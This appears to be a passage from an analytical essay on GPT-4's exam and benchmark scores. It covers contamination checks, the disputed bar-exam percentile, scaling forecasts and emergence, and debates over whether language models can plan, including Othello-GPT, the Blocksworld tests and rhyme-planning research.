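The gains in science were as large. The calculus score rose from the lowest mark to the second-highest, and the biology olympiad result from the lower third of the field to the very top. Within days of the release, a Microsoft team wrote that GPT-4 showed "sparks" of artificial general intelligence. But on several other tests OpenAI reported, scores hardly changed.

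On AMC 10, the mathematics contest for younger students, GPT-4 answered 5 of the 25 questions correctly, which is the expected score from guessing among five options. GPT-3.5 answered one more correctly, a difference too small to be meaningful. GPT-4 answered 10 of 25 correctly on AMC 12, which is supposed to be harder, and luck may also account for part of the difference between its two results.

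In programming, GPT-4's success rate fell steeply as problems got harder. It solved 31 of 41 easy Leetcode problems, 21 of 80 medium ones and 3 of 45 hard ones. Its Codeforces rating was low, at 392, partly because of how OpenAI calculated it. OpenAI ran GPT-4 on ten contests of about six problems each, with ten attempts per problem, and simulated each contest 100 times. In about half the simulations the model solved nothing, which counted as a rating of 0 and pulled down the average. GPT-4's rating in its best contest was about 1,300, and GPT-3.5's was about 1,000.

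### What separates the strong results from the weak ones

Whether a candidate can reach the answer by recalling a fact or applying a standard method explains GPT-4's results better than the subject or the difficulty for people. GPT-4 did better on calculus than on the AMC contests, though both are mathematics, and better in the biology olympiad than on a contest for fifteen-year-olds. A calculus exam asks for techniques that textbooks teach through thousands of worked examples. Contest organizers look for problems that no familiar technique solves directly, so the solver has to find an approach, and often has to abandon one.

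Zheng's results fit this. On MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions, the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5 scored 33.4% and GPT-4 only 38.6%, though GPT-4 was clearly better at ordinary word problems. Cobbe and colleagues had suggested in 2021 that a model that writes one token after another has no mechanism for correcting its own errors, so a solution that goes wrong soon becomes unrecoverable. A routine problem has few steps where this can happen. Hendrycks's team had earlier guessed that GPT-3 picked up facts more readily than procedures. By 2023 models had largely learned the standard procedures too, but they still struggled with problems that need a new one. The reasoning models that appeared from 2024 are far better at competition mathematics and programming.

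The English exams contain no puzzles, so their results need a different explanation. GPT-4 did no better than GPT-3.5 on any of the three tests of English writing, even though language models are best known for fluent prose. It didn't struggle with essays in general, since it earned over 90% of the marks for written answers in both AP US History and AP World History. History essays earn most of their credit for accurate content, while the English papers give more weight to close reading and the quality of an argument. GPT-4 also got only 53% of the multiple-choice questions right in AP English Language.

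This evidence is limited. Each AP English exam had three essays and the GRE had two, one or two graders read them, and the marking scales are so coarse that a real improvement could have left the mark unchanged. Still, the three results don't support the idea that GPT-4 wrote better than its predecessor.

### Predicting GPT-4 from smaller models

To estimate how good GPT-4 would be before training ended, OpenAI predicted its final loss from much smaller models, using the curve L(C) = aC^b + c. It made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using partial results from that run. It measured the loss on its own internal code, which it had kept out of the training data.

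OpenAI did not publish the constants, but made-up values show how the method works. Let C be computing power as a fraction of GPT-4's, and suppose that a = 0.3, b = −0.1 and c = 1. The losses are then:

- at a millionth of GPT-4's computing power, 1 + 0.3 × 10^0.6 ≈ 2.19;
- at a ten-thousandth, 1 + 0.3 × 10^0.4 ≈ 1.75;
- at the full amount, 1 + 0.3 = 1.30.

Each hundredfold increase in computing power removes 37% of the part of the loss above 1. Someone who has trained only the small models can measure that rate and extend it two more steps, which takes that part of the loss from 0.75 to 0.48 and then to 0.30. The main danger is misjudging c, the level the loss can't fall below however much computing power is used.

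Few people care about a loss of 1.30 as such, so OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would pass problems in HumanEval. It used the relation

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k),

where E is the average over a group of problems, and α and k are positive constants. For a problem that the model passes every time, the negative logarithm is 0, and it grows as the pass rate falls. Suppose that k is 0.1 and that a model with a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power passes a typical problem 10% of the time. Its score on the left-hand side is −ln 0.1, or 2.30. A thousandfold increase in C multiplies this by 10^−0.3, or about one half, giving 1.15, and a pass rate of e^−1.15, or 32%. Under the same assumptions, a model with a millionth of the computing power would pass only 1% of the time. On this curve, steady progress on the logarithmic scale looks like a late surge in the pass rate, which may be why new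 abilities can seem to appear suddenly.

OpenAI registered its predictions of GPT-4's HumanEval performance before training ended. It sorted the problems into six groups by difficulty and published the result for the third-easiest, where the prediction was very accurate. Its predictions for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

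The method works only on problems that every small model solves at least once in a large number of attempts, because the logarithm of a zero pass rate is undefined. OpenAI left out the 15 hardest of the 164 problems. The method could therefore forecast how much a weak ability would improve, but not whether an ability that the small models lacked would appear. The report contains no advance predictions for the bar exam, MMLU or the other exams. Performance also did not always follow a smooth trend. GPT-4 reversed a decline on Hindsight Neglect, a task in which the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking regardless of how it turned out.

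### Human preferences and the effect of RLHF

OpenAI compared GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on 5,214 prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT or the OpenAI API, after filtering out very short, very common and disallowed ones. Hired labelers read an answer from each model, in random order and without knowing which was which, and judged which one the user would have wanted. They preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. This is a clear improvement, but a smaller one than the rise from the 10th to the 90th percentile on the bar exam would suggest. Many everyday requests are easy enough that GPT-3.5 already handled them well.

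RLHF barely changed GPT-4's average on the multiple-choice exams, which was 73.7% before it and 74.0% after. Scores on individual exams changed more. Chemistry rose from 58.3% to 71.7%, and microeconomics fell from 90.0% to 76.7%. Some of this is probably noise, since the chemistry exam had 60 questions and the microeconomics exam had 30. OpenAI did not compare written answers, because the base model is bad at following the instructions in those questions.

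GPT-3.5 seems to have lost more from its training to follow instructions. Zheng and colleagues tested one of its base models and a version OpenAI had tuned on instructions. The tuned version scored 7 points lower on MMLU and 13 points lower on GSM8K, but 5 points higher on HumanEval.

When the base GPT-4 model gave an MMLU answer a probability of 80%, that answer was right about 80% of the time. After RLHF, the model's confidence matched its accuracy much less closely. But RLHF greatly improved GPT-4's results on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular falsehoods, on which the base model had been only slightly better than GPT-3.5. Both changes affect how far a user should trust GPT-4's answers, though its average exam score stayed the same.

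### Why the comparison cannot isolate scale

According to OpenAI's report, GPT-4 is a Transformer, the same broad type of network as GPT-3, and was trained on both public and licensed data. OpenAI withheld the number of parameters, the hardware, the computing power, the make-up of the data and the details of the training method, citing competition and safety.

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations and training GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵, nearly 70 times as many. The GPT-3 figure follows from numbers that OpenAI published, but the GPT-4 figure depends on indirect evidence and could easily be off by a factor of two. According to the scaling law that Kaplan's team fitted in 2020, 70 times the computing power would lower the loss by about a fifth if nothing else changed.

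OpenAI had already trained GPT-3.5 with code and human feedback, and for GPT-4 it added problems from mathematics benchmarks to the training data. By 2023 it also had the corrected rule for dividing computing power between parameters and training text, though it has not said whether GPT-4 followed it. Any of these changes could have raised some scores without a larger computing budget.

Much of the improvement came before GPT-4. In Zheng's tests, GPT-3 scored 34.3% on MMLU and the base model for GPT-3.5 scored 69.1%, which accounts for 35 of the 49 points between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On GSM8K, the same two models scored 12.1% and 60.2%. OpenAI trained the GPT-3.5 base model on both text and code, but has not published enough about its size or training to show which difference from GPT-3 raised the scores.

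OpenAI's forecasts are better evidence about scale than any comparison between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The small models shared GPT-4's training method and differed mainly in the computing power used to train them, so scale is the natural explanation for the steady improvement on both curves. But the curves cover token prediction in computer code and the writing of short Python functions, and OpenAI published none for the exams or for any task that takes more than a few minutes.

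## What the exam and benchmark scores measured

### How GPT-4 reached the "top 10%" on the bar exam

OpenAI's most quoted claim about GPT-4 was that its bar exam score put it in the top 10% of test takers. The GPT-4 report gives no source for this percentile, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, traced the figure to a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the test for OpenAI. They had looked up GPT-4's score on a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois, where 300 points out of 400 was at the 90th percentile.

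Most law graduates first take the bar exam in July, and many who fail try again in February. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 candidates were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the Illinois charts was about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score drops to the 68th percentile on the July chart.

July candidates include some repeaters too, so Martínez also estimated how GPT-4 compares with first-time candidates alone. Their average is about 287.6, and Martínez assumed that their scores follow a normal curve, with a spread inferred from New York's pass rate. The resulting percentiles imply a standard deviation of about 35 points. GPT-4's 298 is then 10.4/35, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, and 62% of a normal distribution lies below that point. About 31% of first-time candidates score below 270, the most common pass mark.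 Among the 69% who pass, GPT-4 therefore beats 62 − 31 = 31, which is 45% of them. (The paper's abstract says 48%, but its results say 45%.)

| GPT-4's percentile among | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written half |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90 | 95 | 69 |
| July candidates, Illinois | 68 | 86 | 48 |
| First-time candidates | 62 | 79 | 42 |
| People who passed | 45 | 69 | 15 |

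The last figure is probably a little low, because Martínez treated everyone who scored below 135 on the written half as having failed. Some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers, much as GPT-4 did.

The essay marking is also open to question. *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024) reports that two team members, a law professor and a practising attorney, agreed on the marks together. They gave GPT-4 an average of 4.2 out of 6, where 4 usually counts as a pass. Official graders follow a detailed marking guide and practise on 30 essays before they start. Katz's team instead compared GPT-4's answers with good answers by real candidates, and nobody outside the state bars knows what marks those candidates' answers received. The team's graders also knew that a model had written the essays, although other lawyers who read samples blind gave marks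 at least as high. Martínez calculates that if the written score were 9 points too high, GPT-4's essays would fall from the 48th percentile of July candidates to the 31st.

Katz and Bommarito defended the 90th percentile figure. According to Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023), they called it conservative because they had excluded GPT-4's high essay scores and compared the model with candidates from before the pandemic, which may have set students back. Neither point addresses the objection to using a February exam, and Martínez seems clearly right about the percentile.

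GPT-4's pass is much less in doubt. It scored 28 points above the usual pass mark, so the essay marks would have to be badly wrong to change the result. Martínez also repeated the multiple-choice half 50 times and got an average of 75.6%, against the original 75.7%. Among first-time candidates, GPT-3.5 was at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd, so most of the improvement over GPT-3.5 remains too.

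Even a corrected percentile depends on the prompt. GPT-4 got 70.9% of the multiple-choice half right when the prompt only told it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included worked examples. Those scores fall at the 70th and 95th percentiles among July candidates.

### Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, could raise a score above what the model's ability alone would earn. To check for it, OpenAI removed spaces and punctuation, picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and searched the training data for them. It marked a question as contaminated if any of the three matched. For the exams, OpenAI then rescored GPT-4 without the marked questions and reported the lower of the two scores.

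The check found no matches for the bar exam, but it found matches for about 0.6% of MMLU, 1% of GSM8K, 25% of HumanEval and 39% of the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Removing the matches lowered the HumanEval score only from 67.0% to 65.6%. On the LSAT, GPT-4 did worse on the questions that matched (64%) than on the rest (84%), the opposite of what memorization would produce. On the multiple-choice part of AP English Literature, it did better on the questions that matched (76%) than on the rest (60%). A match doesn't show that GPT-4 had seen the answer, because the search ignored answers, and a literature question may match only because it quotes a well-known poem.

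The check's larger weakness is that it could miss reworded copies of a question. If a 300-character question had one digit changed near the middle, the check would miss the copy only if all three stretches overlapped the change, which happens less than 1% of the time. But if the copy differs at least every 50 characters, as it might when someone rewrites a problem with new names and numbers, no stretch can match. In *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor called the method "superficial and sloppy" for this reason.

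Programming contests allow a better test, because they keep producing new problems and most of GPT-4's training data ends in September 2021. The programmer Horace He found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten easy problems from before 2021 on the contest site Codeforces, and none of ten recent ones. Narayanan and Kapoor then tried problems from different parts of 2021. GPT-4 regularly solved easy ones published before 5 September but none published after 12 September. Given only a problem's title, it could also produce a link to the contest where the problem had appeared.

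These samples were tiny, and the newer problems might have been harder. But Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested far more Codeforces problems and found the same steep fall after September 2021 at every level of difficulty. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) found that, among older problems, GPT-4 did better on those that appeared more often on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. After the cutoff, this link mostly disappeared. GPT-4 had seen a small amount of data from after the cutoff, which would, if anything, weaken the contrast. Memorization therefore explains much of GPT-4's success on old contest problems, but it didn't inflate the model's low Codeforces rating, which came from recent contests.

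School mathematics turned out differently, even though GPT-4's training data included some of the practice problems from GSM8K. These made up a tiny fraction of the data, so GPT-4 may or may not have seen any particular one. To test whether models had merely learned the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, had people write GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty. Some smaller models did markedly worse on GSM1k than on GSM8K, but GPT-4 and other leading models did about equally well on both. GPT-4 could evidently solve such problems without having seen them, though the comparison doesn't show how much practice on similar problems had helped.

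Contamination is harder to judge for MMLU. *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (Deng et al., 2023) hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked models to supply it. GPT-4 produced the exact missing text 57% of the time. Some wrong options are easy to guess, but this rate is hard to reconcile with a contamination rate of 0.6%. ChatGPT produced the exact text 52% of the time. If both models had seen the test to a similar extent, contamination is a poor explanation for GPT-4's 16-point lead over GPT-3.5, although it may have raised both scores.

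The bar exam is fairly well protected against questions having appeared in the training data. Its essay questions date from July 2022, ten months after most of GPT-4's training data ends. But the multiple-choice questions were official questions from earlier exams, so GPT-4 could have seen closely similar ones in study guides.

Most of the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on the exams and benchmarks therefore seems real, in the sense that GPT-4 could answer new questions of the same kind. The clear exception is contest programming, where success on old problems barely predicted success on new ones.

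### Why some scores seem to leap

Some abilities appeared to arrive suddenly as models grew. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring rule often creates the sudden improvement.

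Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns credit only if every token is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. The table shows six imaginary models, each larger than the one before.

| Model | Accuracy on each token | Accuracy on the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.1% |
| B | 60% | 0.6% |
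| C | 70% | 2.8% |
| D | 80% | 10.7% |
| E | 90% | 34.9% |
| F | 99% | 90.4% |

Accuracy on each token rises by about ten points at every step. Accuracy on the whole answer barely changes over the first two steps, then rises by almost 80 points over the last two. On a test of 100 questions, models A and B would probably both score zero, so the ability would seem to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer's team tested this explanation on models from the GPT-3 family. When they scored arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens in each answer, instead of requiring an exact match, the sudden improvement became gradual. On BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed cases of emergence appeared under two scoring rules: exact match, and multiple-choice grading that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. The team also produced sudden leaps in image-processing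 networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

The usual reply is that people often need the whole answer to be right. A bank can't use a sum with nine of its ten digits right, and a program with one wrong line may not run at all. For someone who needs the complete answer, model F can do something that model C can't, even if the underlying skill improved smoothly. The same arithmetic applies to long tasks. If a system can't recover from mistakes, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time when it gets 99% of its steps right, and about 90% of the time when it gets 99.9% right.

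Evidence suggests that scoring doesn't explain every sudden improvement. An MMLU answer is a single letter, so a correct answer doesn't depend on getting a series of tokens right. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on MMLU and some other tests, models did no better than guessing until their pre-training loss fell below a threshold, even under scoring rules that give partial credit.

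Schaeffer's argument is a good reason not to read a leap in scores as a sudden change inside the model, but it helps less with forecasting. To predict a later model's score from earlier ones, a forecaster would have to measure accuracy on each token and also know how many tokens had to be right. That number is easy to work out for a ten-digit sum, but nobody knows the equivalent for a legal brief or a research project.

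### Why an exam may not measure the same thing in a model

A test has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. Bar exams have some validity for people because human abilities tend to occur together. A law graduate who knows the rules of evidence can usually also remember what a client said last week or notice that a document is missing. The exam doesn't test most of these abilities directly, and nobody had shown that they occurred together in GPT-4.

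Recall is the clearest difference. The bar exam is closed-book, but Martínez points out that GPT-4 effectively takes it open-book because it has absorbed so much legal text. The exam also covers general principles instead of the law of any one state, and it includes multiple-choice questions, which aren't part of a lawyer's usual work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that any two bar exam questions resemble each other more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so training on old questions could make a model seem more useful in practice than it is, even if no question repeats.

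A small experiment shows how much a score can overstate competence. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on just 20 practice questions from each of seven legal subjects. On the multiple-choice questions that Katz's team had used, its best run scored 67%, almost equal to the human average of 67.5%. The typical run scored only 54%, however, and the best run before training had already reached 62%. Some of the improvement also came from learning to format answers properly, because software couldn't read 30% of them before training. Still, few people would expect a model that runs on a single graphics card to do the work of an average law graduate.

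The best evidence for GPT-4 comes from the bar exam's performance test. Candidates receive a file of facts and a small library of laws and cases from an invented state, and write a legal document using only these. Remembering real law helps little and can mislead, because the invented law may differ. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to find this harder than the essays, but it scored 4.2 out of 6 on both. In a problem about ending a marriage, it correctly reasoned that a court could annul the marriage but had no power over the couple's property in another state, a distinction ChatGPT missed. GPT-4 could apparently apply unfamiliar rules to unfamiliar facts, which is hard to explain as memorization.

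Katz's team gave GPT-4 the exam's written questions one part at a time, because it had found that models wrote fuller answers that way. The exam's writers had already selected the relevant documents and divided each problem into parts. A lawyer with a new client has to work out what the problem is, which facts are missing and what to do first. GPT-4's score is therefore decent evidence that it could complete a well-defined piece of legal reasoning a few pages long, but weak evidence that it could run a case.

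In *Caveat Lector*, Mik (2024) made a broader version of this objection. Mik argued that lawyers produce text for a purpose, and that a reader without legal training may mistake fluent text for correct text. Mik also claimed that language models cannot understand language or carry out complex reasoning. Later models' work in mathematics has made that claim untenable, but the warning about fluent mistakes doesn't depend on it.

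### When the benchmarks stopped separating models

In June 2024, fifteen months after GPT-4's release, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 88.7% on MMLU, 96.4% on GSM8K and 92.0% on HumanEval. The three tests were close to saturation, the point at which top scores are too near the maximum to distinguish between models.

The benchmarks contained mistakes. Gema and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain an error, such as a wrong answer in the key or more than one correct option. Of the virology questions they examined, 57% were faulty. Even a model that knew every subject perfectly would lose several points on MMLU because of these errors. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, or 11%.

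Errors in a benchmark's questions and answers matter little when models score 50%, but they can hide large differences between models with nearly perfect scores. In *GSM8K-Platinum* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues rechecked the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, removed 110 that were ambiguous or otherwise flawed, and corrected the answers to 10 more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the largest Llama 3.1 model each made 45 mistakes on the original test. On the cleaned version, Claude made 2 and Llama made 17.

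Scores on small tests are also noisy. If HumanEval's 164 problems are a random sample of all similar problems, a score of 67% has a standard error of √(0.67 × 0.33 / 164), or about 3.7 points. GPT-4's lead of 1.2 points over GPT-3.5 with the CodeT method was well within this error. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 16% of the papers presenting them used statistical tests to compare models. Many of the benchmarks were also meant to measure qualities, such as reasoning, whose definition is disputed.

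Newer benchmarks are designed to avoid some of these weaknesses. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) keep adding problems from recent programming contests to *LiveCodeBench Pro*, so models are less likely to have seen them. Medallists from international olympiads label every problem by the kind of algorithm it needs, so researchers can see which kinds of problem a model fails on as well as how often it fails.

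New questions and accurate answer keys make a score a more reliable measure of how well a model does on the test, but they can't show what else it can do. Researchers can only find that out by giving models the work itself, as Hong did in late 2026 with tasks from Epoch AI.

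## Arguments that good text does not imply planning, and the replies

Few of the tests that GPT-4 passed involved planning, so its scores did not show whether it could plan. Critics instead based their arguments on how language models work and the data they are trained on. Six of these arguments came up repeatedly between 2020 and 2024, and some are much stronger than others.

### Form and meaning

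The most sweeping argument is that a model cannot learn what words mean from text alone. In *Climbing towards NLU*, the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) defined meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is what a speaker intends to communicate with it. For example, the intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. A language model's training data contain expressions but no intents, and Bender and Koller argued that no amount of text would reveal which intents the expressions go with.

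Bender and Koller illustrated this argument with a story. Two English speakers on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. An octopus that has never seen land taps the cable, learns to predict one islander's replies, then cuts the cable and takes that islander's place. It manages small talk well. When the other islander describes a newly invented coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that reply used to follow similar messages. Then a bear attacks, and the islander asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. When Bender and Koller put a similar question to GPT-2, it continued with "You're not going to get away with this!" In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors called language models "stochastic parrots", because they string words together by probability, without reference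 to meaning.

Defenders of the models replied, much as supporters of the scaling hypothesis had, that predicting text well enough requires some model of whatever produced it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) tested this with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The team trained a small GPT-style network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was a single token, such as E6, and the network received neither the rules nor a picture of the board.

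On new games, Othello-GPT's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, the team trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four opening moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. Its error rate on games it had never seen was still 0.02%.

The team then looked for the board inside the network by training a probe, a small second network that receives only Othello-GPT's internal activations and classifies each square as empty, black or white. At best, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares, against roughly 26% when it was given activations from an untrained network. A probe might pick up information that Othello-GPT never uses, so the team also altered the activations until the probe gave a different colour for one square. Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the altered board.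 Measured against the new set of legal moves, they had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the alteration. The method worked equally well on positions that can't arise in a legal game.

These experiments refute the claim that predicting sequences teaches a network only which tokens often occur together. Bender and Koller make a narrower claim, that training on text alone cannot teach a model how words relate to things outside language. Nothing connected Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board to real discs until the researchers built a probe to read it. But for planning, that connection matters less than knowing which moves are possible and what each one changes, and Othello-GPT had learned both.

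Bender and Koller also limited the octopus argument to models that learn only from text, and they accepted that the automatic tests in published code give partial information about what programs do. GPT-4 learned from images and human feedback as well as text. Chatbots now give sensible advice about bears and sticks, but Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still calls the appearance of a single, flexibly learning technology an illusion.

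Othello-GPT is weaker evidence about planning itself. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) points out that Othello-GPT's training games used random legal moves, whereas a system like AlphaZero trains to win. Othello-GPT kept track of the board, but its training did not reward choosing one legal move over another. A model trained on general text may also track a board less reliably. In a LessWrong discussion, *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, one participant had GPT-4 play chess against a strong program. GPT-4 played legal moves for more than 20 turns, then lost track of its king and rooks and proposed three illegal moves.

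### Language and thought

In *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) accept that models have learned a great deal from text, but distinguish two kinds of skill. Formal competence is knowing the rules and patterns of a language, such as that "the dogs in my bedroom" takes "are" and not "is". Functional competence is using language to get things done, which also requires reasoning, knowledge of the world and an idea of what other people think. The human brain uses different machinery for each. Next-word prediction reliably teaches formal competence, but progress on functional competence has been patchy. Fluent text therefore doesn't prove that a model can reason. Mahowald and colleagues call the opposite assumption the "good at language -> good at thought" fallacy.

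The team's evidence comes from brain scans and patients. A network of areas, usually on the left side of the brain, responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic, solve logic problems or read computer programs. Logical reasoning uses a different network even when the problem is in words. People with global aphasia, who have lost nearly all their language, can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems.

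The worry about GPT-4 is that it might have language without thought. Semantic dementia, which Mahowald's team also discusses, is a better comparison than aphasia, which shows that people can think without language. Patients with semantic dementia can still speak but lose ordinary knowledge, such as the colour of a pumpkin.

Neither condition shows that the two skills develop separately. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) argues that adults may use different brain mechanisms for language and thought even if the two developed together in childhood. Mahowald's team grants that children who gain access to language late are also late in learning to reason about other people, and that a model could in principle acquire much of functional competence from text, because text contains so much human knowledge.

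Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might need separate mechanisms for formal and functional language skills. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for this division in five models. For each of ten tasks, they found a circuit, the smallest set of connections that could still perform the task with the rest of the model disabled. Circuits for formal tasks shared few connections with circuits for functional tasks, but also few with each other, so there was no single "language area". However, a circuit from one formal task usually did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones. The evidence for a division like the brain's is therefore mixed, and the models' reasoning was improving quickly anyway.

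The argument is therefore that readers shouldn't treat good prose as evidence of sound content, and GPT-3's convincing but false article about the Methodist church shows why. The argument doesn't set a limit on what a language model can learn, and Mahowald's team says explicitly that functional competence is not out of reach.

### Recalling plans instead of making them

Even a correct plan may not show that a model planned. In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024), a researcher in automated planning, argues that language models do "approximate retrieval", meaning they reconstruct likely continuations of a prompt from patterns in their training text. This often produces a good plan because the web contains a vast number of them. Nothing in next-token training requires a model to derive a plan from the rules of the problem. Kambhampati compares a model's correct plan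 to a candidate's answer when an interviewer asks why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning when it was new, but now it mostly shows whether the candidate has practised.

Kambhampati's group tested the idea on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about restacking blocks one at a time. In some problems, they replaced the names of the actions and objects with unrelated words or random strings, which leaves the logic unchanged but makes similar plans in the training data harder to match. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam et al., 2023) reports that GPT-4 solved about a third of the ordinary problems and very few of the renamed ones, while conventional planning software solves both kinds easily.

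This is good evidence that GPT-4's successes depended on familiar wording, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 was only retrieving. A system that reasons unreliably, and uses the meanings of words to keep track, would also do worse when "pick up" was replaced with a random string, as would many people.

The word "retrieval" can also mislead, because a language model is too small to store a prediction for every context. Kambhampati describes GPT-3.5 as roughly a 3,001-gram model, meaning that it predicts each token from the previous 3,000. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table of every possible context would need 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ entries, a number with about 14,000 digits. GPT-3 has only 175 billion parameters, so it has to compute most of its predictions by some general method, as Othello-GPT did for openings it had never seen. Kambhampati agrees that models recombine what they have learned and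 do not look up whole answers, so the disagreement is about how much recombination should count as planning.

If a model plans better after further training on solved problems, Kambhampati argues that the training has converted planning into memory. By that standard, no amount of success on a familiar kind of puzzle could show that a model plans, but success on disguised puzzles could, so the disguised version is the more useful test.

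Kambhampati's most durable point is that knowing which actions exist is different from fitting them together into a plan. A model asked to plan a wedding can list a venue, a caterer, a band and invitations. Such a list tends to impress readers, and few check whether the plan sends the invitations before setting the date. Kambhampati adds that people who correct a model's plan until it works may be doing the planning themselves. He compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues.

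### Limited computation per token

The next argument is that a model's fixed amount of computation per token limits its ability to plan. GPT-3 passes each token through 96 layers, whether the question is easy or hard. Finding a plan often takes search, which means trying a sequence of actions and going back when it fails. With three possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences. A search program runs for longer on a harder problem, but a model that must answer directly can't, and it can't erase a first step that turns out to be wrong.

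Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can’t Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, conclude that a system that takes constant time per token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Their example is the question of whether a theorem follows from a set of statements in first-order logic. No program can answer every such question in a fixed time, yet a language model will say yes or no as quickly as it would to any other question. Yann LeCun, who then led Meta's AI research, makes the same objection in his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI* (2024).

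A chain of thought removes the fixed limit, because every token the model writes starts another pass through the layers and becomes input to later ones. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal analysed an idealized version of the transformer, the type of network GPT-4 uses. They found that without intermediate steps, it can solve only problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input.

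Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, and asks where each cup ends up. If a widely held conjecture is true, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly for every length of shuffle without writing intermediate steps. The task is easy if it can write down the positions after each swap, because each step then depends only on the previous line and one swap. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if the number of steps may grow as any fixed power of the input's length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with T written steps, a transformer of fixed depth can imitate any circuit of T logic gates, in effect by writing down the output of one gate at a time.

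These theorems show that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. GPT-4 illustrates this. Valmeekam and colleagues gave it an example that showed the state of the blocks before and after every move, but writing out these states barely improved its Blocksworld score.

A lack of search also cannot explain those failures, because finding a valid Blocksworld plan requires no search. Putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up always works, though the plan may be longer than necessary. The limit on computation per token does constrain direct answers to hard problems, but GPT-4 also failed at problems well within that limit.

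### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

One argument that language models don't plan is that they output only one token at a time. LeCun wrote in his slides that they "can't plan their answer". In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found a counterexample in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024. When they gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

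The researchers examined the model's internal activations at the end of the first line, before it had written the second. Patterns representing "rabbit" and "habit", two possible rhymes, were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" pattern, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they instead added a pattern for "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green", though this spoiled the rhyme. The model had evidently selected the last word first and then written the rest of the line to lead to it.

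This is planning in a modest sense, since a goal several words ahead shaped the steps towards it. It shows that a model trained to predict the next token can also anticipate later ones. A poet who starts a line without a rhyme in mind often gets stuck, so even a model trained only to predict poems does better if it anticipates the line's last word.

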